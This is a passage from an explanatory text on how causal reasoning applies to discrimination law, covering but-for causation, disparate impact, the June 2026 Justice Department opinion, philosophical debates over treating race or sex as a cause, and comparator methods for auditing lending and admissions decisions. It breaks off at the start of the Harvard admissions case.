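In the earlier certificate example, the employer hires 50 of every 100 certificate holders from group 0 and 40 of every 100 from group 1. If there is no confounding, at least ten of the 60 rejected members of group 1 would have got the job as members of group 0, so PN is at least 17%. But the same hiring rates could also give a PN of 83% if some interviewers prefer group 0 and others prefer group 1. If the members of group 1 had belonged to group 0, the employer might then have hired 50 of the 60 people it rejected and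 rejected all 40 it hired.

A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. Here the records are compatible with either answer, however many applicants they cover. The claimant needs other evidence, such as an interviewer's notes.

The problem does not arise when sex is an input to a known formula, as in the Finnish credit case.

### Two sufficient causes

The but-for test can miss both causes of a decision when either would have been enough on its own. Suppose a warehouse manager rejects all women and everyone without a forklift licence, and a woman without a licence applies. Her sex is not a but-for cause of her rejection, because he would also have rejected a man without a licence. The missing licence is not a but-for cause either, because he would have rejected a woman who had one.

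Title VII has a second test that avoids this result. Since 1991, a claimant has been able to establish a violation by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. The woman could win on this basis. But if the manager proves he would have rejected her anyway, the court cannot award damages or order him to hire her. It can still declare that he broke the law, order him to stop and make the employer pay her legal fees.

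The closest causal quantity is a comparison in which the other cause may change. Let ℓ be whether the applicant has a licence. Sex matters to the manager's decisions if, for some value of ℓ:

Ŷ(1, ℓ) ≠ Ŷ(0, ℓ)

Sex passes the test, because among applicants with licences the manager hires men and rejects women. Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern have based formal definitions of an "actual cause" on this idea, adding conditions to exclude irrelevant factors.

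Without such conditions the formula is too broad. If a program uses sex only to break ties, sex can change some decisions, but it plays no part in rejecting an applicant who scores far below the pass mark. The legal test also concerns a motive, and a program has none. A court would have to decide whether the weight a program gives to sex counts as a motive, or look for the motive in the people who built or chose the program.

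The second cause may not show up in the data. If no woman who applies has a licence, the manager's records show that he rejected every unlicensed applicant, male or female. An analyst would have no licensed women to compare with the licensed men, and so could not estimate how he treats licensed women. An email in which he says he does not hire women would be far more useful.

The motivating-factor test applies only to some claims. The Supreme Court requires but-for causation for age discrimination and, since *Comcast*, for claims under the 1866 law. Someone who says an employer rejected her for being both Black and over 40 may therefore have to meet one test for race and another for age.

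### Motive in Britain and the United States

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James paid 75p while his wife paid nothing, though both were 61. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to disadvantage men. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the policy was direct discrimination regardless of the council's motive, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

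The case is an awkward fit for the direct effect. In a causal graph, sex influences the price through pension status:

sex → pension status → price

If the analyst treats pension status as a mediator and holds it fixed, sex has no direct effect on the price. The Lords in effect counted the path through pension status, which looks more like the total effect. But British law cannot count every path of this kind as direct discrimination. If a woman is refused a job because of a career break she would not have taken as a man, she might have been hired but for her sex, yet courts would normally treat her case as indirect discrimination. The pension case was different because pension status depended on sex by definition. An analyst would need to know that legal fact to label the path correctly, since the numbers might look the same in both cases.

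Averages can also hide this kind of discrimination. The rule affected only people aged 60 to 64, so the average effect of sex on what swimmers paid may have been tiny, even though the effect on Mr James was the full price of admission.

When the rule is not based on a protected attribute, British courts usually examine why the decision-maker acted. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that race need only have significantly influenced the decision, and that the influence could be unconscious. The warehouse manager would probably lose in Britain too.

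Purpose matters more in American law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave military veterans preference for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court rejected her constitutional claim because she had not shown that the state chose the rule at least partly "because of" its effect on women, rather than "in spite of" it.

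This is also a causal claim, but the cause is the expected disparity and the effect is the law. The counterfactual is whether the state would have passed the law if the law had not disadvantaged women. Data on applicants contain no direct evidence about that, because they record what happened after the state adopted the law.

### Did the practice cause the disparity?

In a disparate impact case, the natural quantity is the change in the gap when the employer replaces one practice with another. Let D(p) be the gap between the groups' selection rates under practice p. The effect of using p instead of p′ is:

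D(p) − D(p′)

For the timed test at the start of this section, this is 10 − 0, or ten percentage points.

The U.S. Supreme Court named the legal requirement "robust causality" in a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Texas had approved low-income housing tax credits for 49.7% of the non-elderly units proposed in areas where under 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. A Dallas non-profit argued that this kept Black families out of the suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. When the case went back to a lower court, the judge dismissed it because the non-profit had blamed the state's use of discretion in general rather than a specific practice.

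The formula requires an alternative, p′, which the legal phrase does not specify. If an employer drops a test and relies more on interviews, the interviews may produce a disparity of their own. Two practices may also each be sufficient to produce a disparity, like the warehouse manager's two reasons. If a minimum height and a strength test exclude the same women, dropping only one leaves the gap unchanged, so neither would count as a cause under a strict but-for comparison. Courts can avoid this result by examining each practice separately, as the Supreme Court did with the promotion exam in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

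Another difficulty is that a practice often produces a disparity only in combination with something outside the employer's control. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), British civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. Indirect discrimination requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, but not between the protected attribute and the disadvantage.

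Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, added that the employer's rule and the reason a group finds it harder to meet are both but-for causes of the disadvantage, because removing either would remove the disadvantage. The employer need not have created the second cause, such as the expectation that women will look after children.

In causal terms, the claimants had to show that the assessment had an effect but did not have to identify the mediators. The legal and statistical meanings of cause match less well for individuals. Suppose 50 of every 100 white candidates pass and 20 of every 100 minority candidates do. On the simplest assumptions, 30 of the 80 minority candidates who failed would have passed if their group had passed at the same rate as white candidates. A statistician could not say which 30. Under *Essop*, each of the 80 has suffered the same disadvantage as the group, unless the employer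 shows that the candidate failed for another reason, such as not turning up or not preparing. The employer may still justify the assessment.

### Who loses when the cause is unclear?

In *Essop*, the claimants did not have to prove every step in the causal explanation. The European Union's equality directives address such gaps with a general rule that once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule.

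The rule grew partly out of *Danfoss* (1989), a dispute about an opaque pay system. A Danish employer paid men 6.85% more than women on average, and workers could not tell how it had set their individual pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system lacks all transparency and women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of workers, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. An employer that cannot explain its own hiring program may be in a similar position.

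This rule determines who loses when a causal quantity is uncertain, so it doesn't correspond to any causal quantity itself. Suppose an expert finds that being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of getting a job by as much as ten percentage points or raises it by as much as two, depending on what happened in interviews that nobody recorded. The expert can report that range honestly without knowing which side it will help. If the claimant has to prove discrimination, she may well lose, but if she has already established enough for a presumption, the employer may lose on the same evidence.

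### The June 2026 opinion

The burden of proof is also central to the current American dispute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the EEOC by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The opinion rejects the 1978 guidelines and calls for three limits on disparate impact claims, covering how employers justify a practice, how claimants prove causation and what alternatives claimants must offer.

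The table compares who has to do what under the statute, the guidelines and the opinion:

| | Title VII since 1991 | 1978 guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which practice caused the disparity? | Claimant must prove it | Employer looks for the cause if its overall process has an unequal effect | Claimant must allege it with supporting facts at the outset, then prove it |
| Is the practice job-related? | Employer must prove it | Employer shows it, mainly through a validation study | Presumed for common tests and checks; a reasonable business purpose is enough |
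| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Claimant must show one if the employer proves business necessity | Employer looks for one as part of the study | Claimant must always prove one that is equally effective, including in cost |

The guidelines would require an employer with the two-stage program to examine both stages and identify the timed test as the cause of the gap. The opinion would require a rejected woman to allege facts pointing to the test when she files her claim, though she may know only that the company selected 300 men and 200 women. The test's effect is ten points in either case, but under the opinion a court could dismiss her claim before anyone measures that effect.

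The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Title VII requires the complaining party to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, since many innocent causes can produce such an imbalance. Congress overturned another part of that decision in 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific cause. The requirement also has a practical argument behind it, because an employer cannot justify a practice until someone has identified it.

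The constitutional argument is that if statistics alone can bring an employer to court, its safest course may be to hire by quota, and the government is not allowed to push employers into discriminating by race. The main example is *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact should be used only to detect practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. On this view, an employer's refusal to adopt an alternative suggests that it wanted the disparity if the alternative costs nothing, but not if it is more expensive.

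That changes the causal question. The claimant would still have to show that the practice caused the disparity, but as evidence that the employer adopted the practice because of the disparity it expected, as in *Feeney*. A model of the applicants can help show that the practice caused the disparity, but it is of little help in showing why the employer adopted it.

### The replies

Critics mostly accept that claimants must prove some causal link. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) explains that workers already have to show significant differences connected to a policy, so employers are not liable for statistical disparities alone. It objects more sharply to the opinion's presumption that common hiring criteria are job-related, which would return to claimants much of the burden of disproving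 the employer's business justification. *Wards Cove* had placed that burden on claimants, and Congress put it back on the employer in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the opinion as making claimants prove both causation and that a practice is unreasonable.

A group of former EEOC leaders replied on 1 July, as summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that since 1964 Title VII has banned not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They note that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case about how electoral districts are drawn. They also say that the Office of Legal Counsel offered no evidence that disparate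 impact law pressures employers into decisions based on race. *Ricci* is one example of this happening, but a single city's decision is not enough to tell how common it is.

The critics have the stronger case on business necessity, where the statute expressly makes the employer prove its defence. On causation, the text supports the Office of Legal Counsel up to a point, but the Office goes beyond the text when it requires proof that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity. *Griggs*, the case that created the doctrine, is hard to explain if an external factor defeats a claim even when the practice was also a but-for cause. Duke Power required a high-school diploma in North Carolina, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school according to the 1960 census. The company had not created that difference, but its requirement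 turned it into a barrier to jobs. Lady Hale described this combination of causes in *Essop*.

The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and then introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

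Automated hiring makes it more important who bears the burden. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC and one of the leaders who signed the July reply, warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). If an employer with full access to the program cannot find the cause, a claimant without access is unlikely to find it. An employer might reply that it should not be liable for a cause that nobody has found. Under *Danfoss*, the lack of an explanation can count against the employer, but under the opinion it counts against the claimant.

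### Withdrawing the guidelines

Husch Blackwell stresses that the opinion does not bind the courts. It also does not change disparate impact claims based on age. Its immediate effect is on federal agencies. The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kotagal objected to the agency's enforcement plan, citing biases in the AI tools that employers increasingly use.

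Four agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978 and are abandoning them separately. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026. The Labor Department's repeal of its regulations containing the guidelines took effect on 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor.

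The EEOC's withdrawal matters most to private employers. In October, the White House was reviewing the agency's proposal, which Law360 described in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but none had appeared when the National Law Review described the timetable.

On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirements without change until June 2029 (DirectEmployers (2026)). The guidelines tell employers to examine the separate parts of any process that has an unequal effect overall. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, employers will have less reason to keep the stage-by-stage figures that a claimant would need to prove which practice caused a disparity.

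## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

A but-for test about race or sex requires imagining the same person with a different race or sex. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl quoted the passage in 2001 to explain why discrimination cases depend on the direct effect. On his reading, an employer may consider qualifications even if race influenced who obtained them, but race must not otherwise affect the decision.

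Critics object that a person's race or sex could not have been different while everything else stayed the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) calls this approach the counterfactual causal model of discrimination and argues that it is wrong. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, wears white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat him.

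The statistician Paul Holland raised a more practical objection in 1986. He argued that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle assign, as a doctor assigns a drug, and nobody can assign a person's race. Some researchers have responded by randomizing a signal of race instead. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But the researchers changed only the names, so a defender of the causal model has to explain why the result is evidence about race.

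### Describing and condemning at once

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can get around the practical problem. She objects that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action. Cowardice is another example, because nobody could pick out cowardly acts without some idea of how people ought to behave in danger.

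If one employer rejects applicants with freckles and another rejects Black applicants, a physical trait causes both decisions, and a causal model could represent them in the same way. Explaining why only the second is racial discrimination requires knowing how slavery, segregation and immigration law gave certain physical traits their importance. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no treatment effect of race can detect discrimination by itself. The analyst also needs an account of what racial categories are and a moral view of which decisions are fair, given what those categories are.

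Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society of Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who must step off the pavement to let them pass. Non-Royals defer to a Royal's status, so an anthropologist who reported that capes make people step aside would have misunderstood the practice. Kohler-Hausmann compares explaining the deference by status to saying that a glass broke because it was fragile, which explains the event by what the glass is made of. In her view, "because of race" is the same kind of explanation and refers to the social relations that make up the category.

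She still regards résumé experiments as evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. Without such a belief, keeping everything else the same can produce a strange test. If a man and a woman attend an interview in identical dresses, only the man breaks a social convention, so the result would be weak evidence of how the employer treats men and women who dress conventionally.

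Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, replies that Kohler-Hausmann conflates explaining why discrimination is wrong with detecting it. A causal test cannot explain why race deserves legal protection and freckles do not. But once legislators have decided which attributes to protect, such a test can help show whether an employer took one of them into account. This is a good answer for a simple case such as the résumé experiment, where few people dispute which applicants deserve equal treatment.

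### Can neighbourhood stay the same when race changes?

In 2020 Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu made a more technical objection. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) calls it the modularity problem. In a structural causal model, an analyst must be able to intervene on each variable separately. She cannot include both "red" and "crimson" as separate variables, because being crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it, and nobody can turn a crimson ball blue and keep it crimson.

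Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that features such as neighbourhood, name and schooling partly constitute race. Where people could live, for example, was part of what made them Black or white in American society. If they are right, a direct effect of race with neighbourhood held fixed has no clear meaning, however good the data, because the analyst is trying to change race while keeping part of it the same.

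The comparison with colours is imperfect, since a crimson ball must be red but a Black family that moves to a white suburb is still Black. Segregated housing may help to define race for a whole society without any one person's address determining that person's race. Some philosophers also hold a thinner view, on which only appearance and ancestry determine a person's race and society gives those features their importance. On that view, neighbourhood can be an ordinary effect of race. Mossé and colleagues defend the thicker view by pointing out that moving can have a racial meaning even when it doesn't change someone's race.

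### The perception of race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer forms that perception at a particular moment, for example on reading an applicant's name, when her schooling and work history are already fixed. The analyst asks what the employer would have done if they had perceived her race differently.

Treating the employer's perception of race or sex as the cause suits disparate treatment claims, which concern the employer's conduct rather than how the applicant's life might have gone. It also covers an employer who gets someone's race wrong. Weinberger thinks that rejecting a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black would not be racial discrimination, but British law protects people in that position, and American courts have disagreed with one another about whether they are protected.

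He is more convincing when he argues that perception cannot replace race throughout a causal graph. An employer's impression today cannot explain why an applicant was unable to get training ten years ago. Greiner and Rubin's approach can therefore define a direct effect but not an indirect effect through qualifications.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what a perception of race contains. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick. People think she is a woman talking to herself, unless she wears a pointed hat, in which case they think she is a witch casting a spell. The hat changes what people think she is doing, as well as who they think she is.

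They apply this to a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. Let Y = 1 if the prosecutor brings charges, let b and w be the perceptions that the person is Black or white, and let x be the rest of the file. The usual effect of perceived race is:

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace it with:

E[Y(b, bx) − Y(w, wx)]

Here bx is the file as the prosecutor understands it when she believes it describes a Black person. Matching a Black and a white suspect's files on one fact can make the suspects differ in how typical they seem to her. If she thinks Black people face a higher risk of arrest, a record with no previous arrests may seem surprising for a Black suspect and ordinary for a white one. If both suspects were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white suspect seems out of place.

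They cite experiments that support this account. In these experiments, Black-sounding names led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records, and people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the finding is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat those files alike. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take account of heavier policing in Black neighbourhoods might expect them to charge Black suspects less often than white suspects with the same record.

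American courts would probably see such an allowance as unequal treatment because of race. The objection is therefore more to the current legal idea of equal treatment than to the study as a test of it. The objection is also compatible with including stereotypes in the effect of perceived race. If an employer rejects an applicant because a Black-sounding name makes her suspect a criminal record, a court can treat this as ordinary disparate treatment. The analyst only has to avoid holding that suspicion fixed.

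### Components and signals

In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a bundle of sticks, made up of components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher can change one component and report its effect without claiming to have changed a person's race as a whole. This approach encourages auditors to say exactly what they changed. But Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain what makes something part of the bundle, so they cannot explain why changing a name tests for racial discrimination and changing a font does not.

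Weinberger's own answer is that a name is a signal of race:

race → name → callback

The experimenter changes the name to one the applicant would plausibly have had if her race had been different. This resembles the art market, where nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offered. Authenticity is valuable only because people value it, yet a painting can be authentic whatever its label says. On this view, race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the signs by which people recognise it. The anthropologist could therefore test how people treat Royals by giving a Non-Royal a Royal's cape and stick.

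A researcher can also compare decisions made when race is visible with decisions made when it is hidden. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers could not see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity in daylight would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

The method works less well when many signals matter at once. Academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man, so copying her smiles did not keep everything else the same. Weinberger accepts that there may be no meaningful answer to how Clinton's sex affected her reception, and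 that his approach cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger must treat names, universities and social position as signals of race rather than parts of it. This assumes a thin view of race, and so avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's problem without solving it.

### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues try to treat race as a cause while keeping the thick view. Their first example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. One causal model of the bird could use exact shades, such as crimson and scarlet, and another could use only broad colours. An alignment is a rule that links the two models, here by mapping crimson and scarlet to red. It is causally consistent if changing the shade and translating the result into the broad model gives the same answer as making the matching change in the broad model directly.

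Race is the broad variable in their proposal, and names, ancestry, schooling and neighbourhood are the detailed ones. Because race and its constituents are in separate models, each model can be modular. Changing race means changing some of its constituents, just as changing red to blue means changing the shade. A résumé experiment then measures the effect of race if:

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

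This equation can easily fail. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé lowers the chance of a callback by three percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by eight. Both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black, but there is no single effect of race until someone decides how to combine the two effects. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is partly moral. They leave open the empirical question of whether such effects are usually similar enough for race to be a useful causal variable.

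They also find two causal claims in the kind of explanation Kohler-Hausmann favours. If a child, Oona, isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", one can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different rules for children. Courts usually ask the equivalent of the first question, while Kohler-Hausmann is more interested in the second.

### Can the facts come before the values?

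In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early draft for a law school workshop, Hu (2026) argues that holding "everything else" fixed does not define Pearl's direct effect, because an analyst can always add another mediator. Even an openly racist employer acts through a feeling of hostility, and the direct effect disappears if the analyst holds that hostility fixed.

To avoid this, the analyst must decide which steps count as part of race's effect on hiring. Hu gives the example of a company that recruits through its employees' friends, where friendships are racially segregated. An analyst who sees segregated networks as one of the ways race affects hiring will let referrals change along with race, while one who sees them as a separate influence will hold referrals fixed. Hu argues that analysts cannot settle this choice from the data, and that it depends partly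 on moral and political views about racial inequality. If so, experts cannot first establish what race causes and then leave the moral questions to others.

This is a serious problem for any plan in which data scientists measure the paths and lawyers judge them. It is less serious for a disparate treatment claim, where hostility is part of the conduct being challenged and there is no good reason to hold it fixed. The law already settles whether to do so, even if that choice is a moral one. In the referral case, the analyst could report the disparity with and without referrals held fixed, and avoid calling either figure the true effect of race.

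### Two comparators for one loan applicant

The choice of what to hold fixed also determines the comparator, the person with whom a court compares the complainant. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine a Latina woman, Nora, who is refused a mortgage. They point out that there are many possible versions of Nora who are not Latina, and that different ideas of similarity can lead to contradictory conclusions about why the lender refused her.

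Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two comparators. The ceteris paribus comparator has the same features as the complainant, or nearly the same, but belongs to another group. The mutatis mutandis comparator has the features that she would have had without the effects of the protected attribute. Let x be the complainant's features, x′ the comparator's, d a measure of the distance between them and ε a small number:

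Identical comparator: d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Adjusted comparator: d(x̃, x′) ≤ ε

Here x̃ is a causal model's estimate of what her features would have been in the other group.

Suppose Nora earns $40,000 and has $12,000 in savings, and the lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least $60,000. Her total is $52,000, so the lender rejects her. It would also reject a male comparator with the same income and savings, so Nora has no evidence of discrimination.

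To construct the adjusted comparator, let A = 1 for Latino applicants and A = 0 for everyone else, and suppose that, in thousands of dollars:

Income = 50 − 8A + U₁

Savings = 15 − 6A + U₂

Nora's figures imply that U₁ = −2 and U₂ = 3, so she earns slightly less and has saved slightly more than the average for her group. Keeping those values and setting A to 0 gives an income of $48,000 and savings of $18,000. The total is $66,000, and the lender would approve the loan.

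In practice, the tests compare groups of real applicants. Situation testing compares the rejection rates of the k Latino applicants most like Nora and the k non-Latino applicants most like her. Counterfactual situation testing replaces the second group with the k non-Latino applicants most like her adjusted version. With k = 25, the lender might have rejected 20 of the Latino applicants, 19 of the non-Latino applicants with finances like Nora's, and five of those with finances like her adjusted version's. Situation testing would then find a difference of one rejection, which could easily be chance, unlike the difference of 15 that counterfactual situation testing would find.

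Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on records of 21,790 applicants to American law schools. They applied an admissions rule of their own, which admitted anyone whose weighted sum of university grades and admission test score passed a cut-off. The table shows how many people each method flagged as possible victims of discrimination:

| k | Race, identical | Race, adjusted | Sex, identical | Sex, adjusted |
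|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

With k = 25, the adjusted comparator flagged 8.4% of non-white applicants, while the identical comparator flagged 1.1%. But the adjusted comparator flagged slightly fewer women, so it does not always find more cases.

The admissions rule ignored race and sex, so a white applicant with exactly the same grades and test score would always have received the same decision. The cases found with the identical comparator must therefore be due to imperfect matches or chance. The adjusted comparator instead captures the estimated influence of race and sex on grades and test scores before anyone applied.

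Alvarez and Ruggieri offer the adjusted comparator partly as a response to Kohler-Hausmann, since it recognises that race affects the rest of a person's life. But the adjusted comparator relies even more heavily on treating race as a cause. The equation for income assumes that being Latina lowers Nora's income by $8,000 and that she would otherwise have been the same person. A critic could reply that lower pay is part of what it means to be Latina in that society.

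The adjusted comparator also fits direct discrimination poorly. Britain's Equality Act requires no material difference between the complainant's circumstances and the comparator's. A lender would say that $14,000 is a material difference. Nora could instead challenge the $60,000 rule as indirect discrimination. She would then compare how real groups of applicants fare under the rule, and would not have to show what her own finances would have been.

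### Which questions need the disputed idea?

Many legal and audit questions require only a perceived or recorded attribute:

| Question | What the analyst changes | Must race or sex itself be a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program use the recorded attribute? | One input field | No |
| Do employers respond to racial cues? | A name or photograph | No, but the cue must be a good signal of race |
| Does a practice cause a disparity? | The practice | No |
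| How much of a gap runs through schooling? | Race, and schooling along with it | Yes |
| Would Nora have got the loan if she had not been Latina, with all that follows from it? | Her ethnicity and everything it influences | Yes |

Disparate impact claims are the clearest case in which race or sex need not be treated as a cause. The alleged cause is a test or a cut-off, which an employer can change. The claimant needs only records of each person's group, and no one has to imagine how an applicant's life would have gone if they were of another race or sex.

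Analysts can sometimes replace a disputed question with a less controversial one. In the earlier certificate example, an analyst could report that the hiring gap would fall from 16 points to ten if a training scheme made the certificate as common in group 1 as in group 0, instead of reporting an indirect effect of six points. This still assumes no confounding and that the employer would treat new certificate holders like existing ones, but it involves changing who holds a certificate, not anyone's race.

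Total effects are harder to defend. The audit by Binkyte and colleagues relies on them, so it has to simulate each applicant's work history as a member of another group. The same is true of counterfactual fairness, a popular standard that requires a program to give Nora and her adjusted version the same chance of each decision. An auditor who uses either approach should say which features she allowed to change and why.

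With software, an auditor can easily answer the narrowest question, whether the entry for sex affects the score, by changing that entry and recalculating, as in the Finnish credit case. This test does not require agreement about the nature of sex. However, the altered record may describe a kind of person who rarely appears in the training data, such as a man who attended a women's college. The program will still give him a score, but that score may be poor evidence of how the program treats real men.

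The test also shows only whether the program uses that field. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's data, changing the recorded race of all 21,790 applicants would not have altered any admission decision. A lender could pass the same test by deleting the field and relying on postcodes instead.

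## Who decides which causes of a disparity are acceptable?

Suppose everyone agrees on the causal graph for a hiring program, and agrees that of a 16-point gap between two groups, ten points run through education, four through applicants' addresses and two through breaks in employment. The graph does not determine which of those points the employer has to remove. Someone must judge whether each path is acceptable, and the formal methods take that judgement as an input, usually under the name of business necessity.

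An analyst may have to make many such judgements. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Lily Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. An analyst decides that hostility towards Black students has unfairly lowered his grades, and looks for a white counterpart to compare him with. If she makes no adjustment, the counterpart has a 3.7. If she uses the gap between Black and white students at Jamal's school, he has a 3.9. If she uses the national gap and places him at a mostly white school nearby, he has a 3.82. These gaps are equally real, but an employer that requires a 3.85 would treat only the 3.9 student differently from Jamal.

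Hu suspects that people label a path unfair because they already dislike the outcome, and would change the label if they rejected the model's result. If so, the causal model adds little. This is a fair criticism of an analyst who is free to relabel paths. Courts have less freedom, because a judge who rejects a diploma requirement for one employer and accepts it for the next has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply.

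### What the law has already decided

American law has settled some paths and left others open:

| Path | Is it acceptable? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Race → decision | No | Congress, in Title VII |
| Race → past exclusion from jobs → seniority → promotion | Yes, if the seniority system is genuine | Congress, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) |
| Sex → military service → government job | Yes, if a law gives veterans preference | Congress, in Title VII |
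| Race → diploma → job that does not need one | No | The Supreme Court, in *Griggs* |
| Sex → previous salary → pay | Disputed | Appeals courts, which disagree |
| Race → postcode → score | Depends on the employer's justification | Usually the employer, unless someone sues |

Under the seniority rule, a causal path can be lawful even if its origin is plainly unjust. Many companies kept Black workers out of better jobs before 1964, so those workers later had less seniority. Congress still chose to protect the expectations of people who had built up seniority.

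The dispute over previous salaries is about values as well as facts. In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), a California education office set a woman's pay by adding 5% to her last salary. The Ninth Circuit held that an employer cannot use previous pay to justify paying a woman less than a man for equal work. The Seventh Circuit had earlier accepted previous pay as a legitimate factor. More data on women's salaries would not reconcile these rulings. Legislatures can settle part of the question, and since 2018 California has barred employers from asking applicants about their previous pay.

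Regulators can also change which causes of a disparity are acceptable. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would presume that common tests are job-related, although the tests have not changed.

The firm usually decides first, and its decision stands unless someone challenges it. The EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact, so challenges now depend mainly on states and private claimants.

### Harvard's personal rating

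In 2014 the group Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants in several areas. Asian American applicants scored higher on average than white applicants on the academic and extracurricular ratings, but lower on the athletic and personal ones. The personal rating covered qualities such as kindness and courage, which officers judged from essays, references and interviews.

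Each side hired an economist, Peter Arcidiacono for SFFA and David Card for Harvard. Both used regression models, which estimate how the chance of admission varies with race among applicants who are otherwise alike on the record. They disagreed about whether "otherwise alike" should include the personal rating:

race → personal rating → admission

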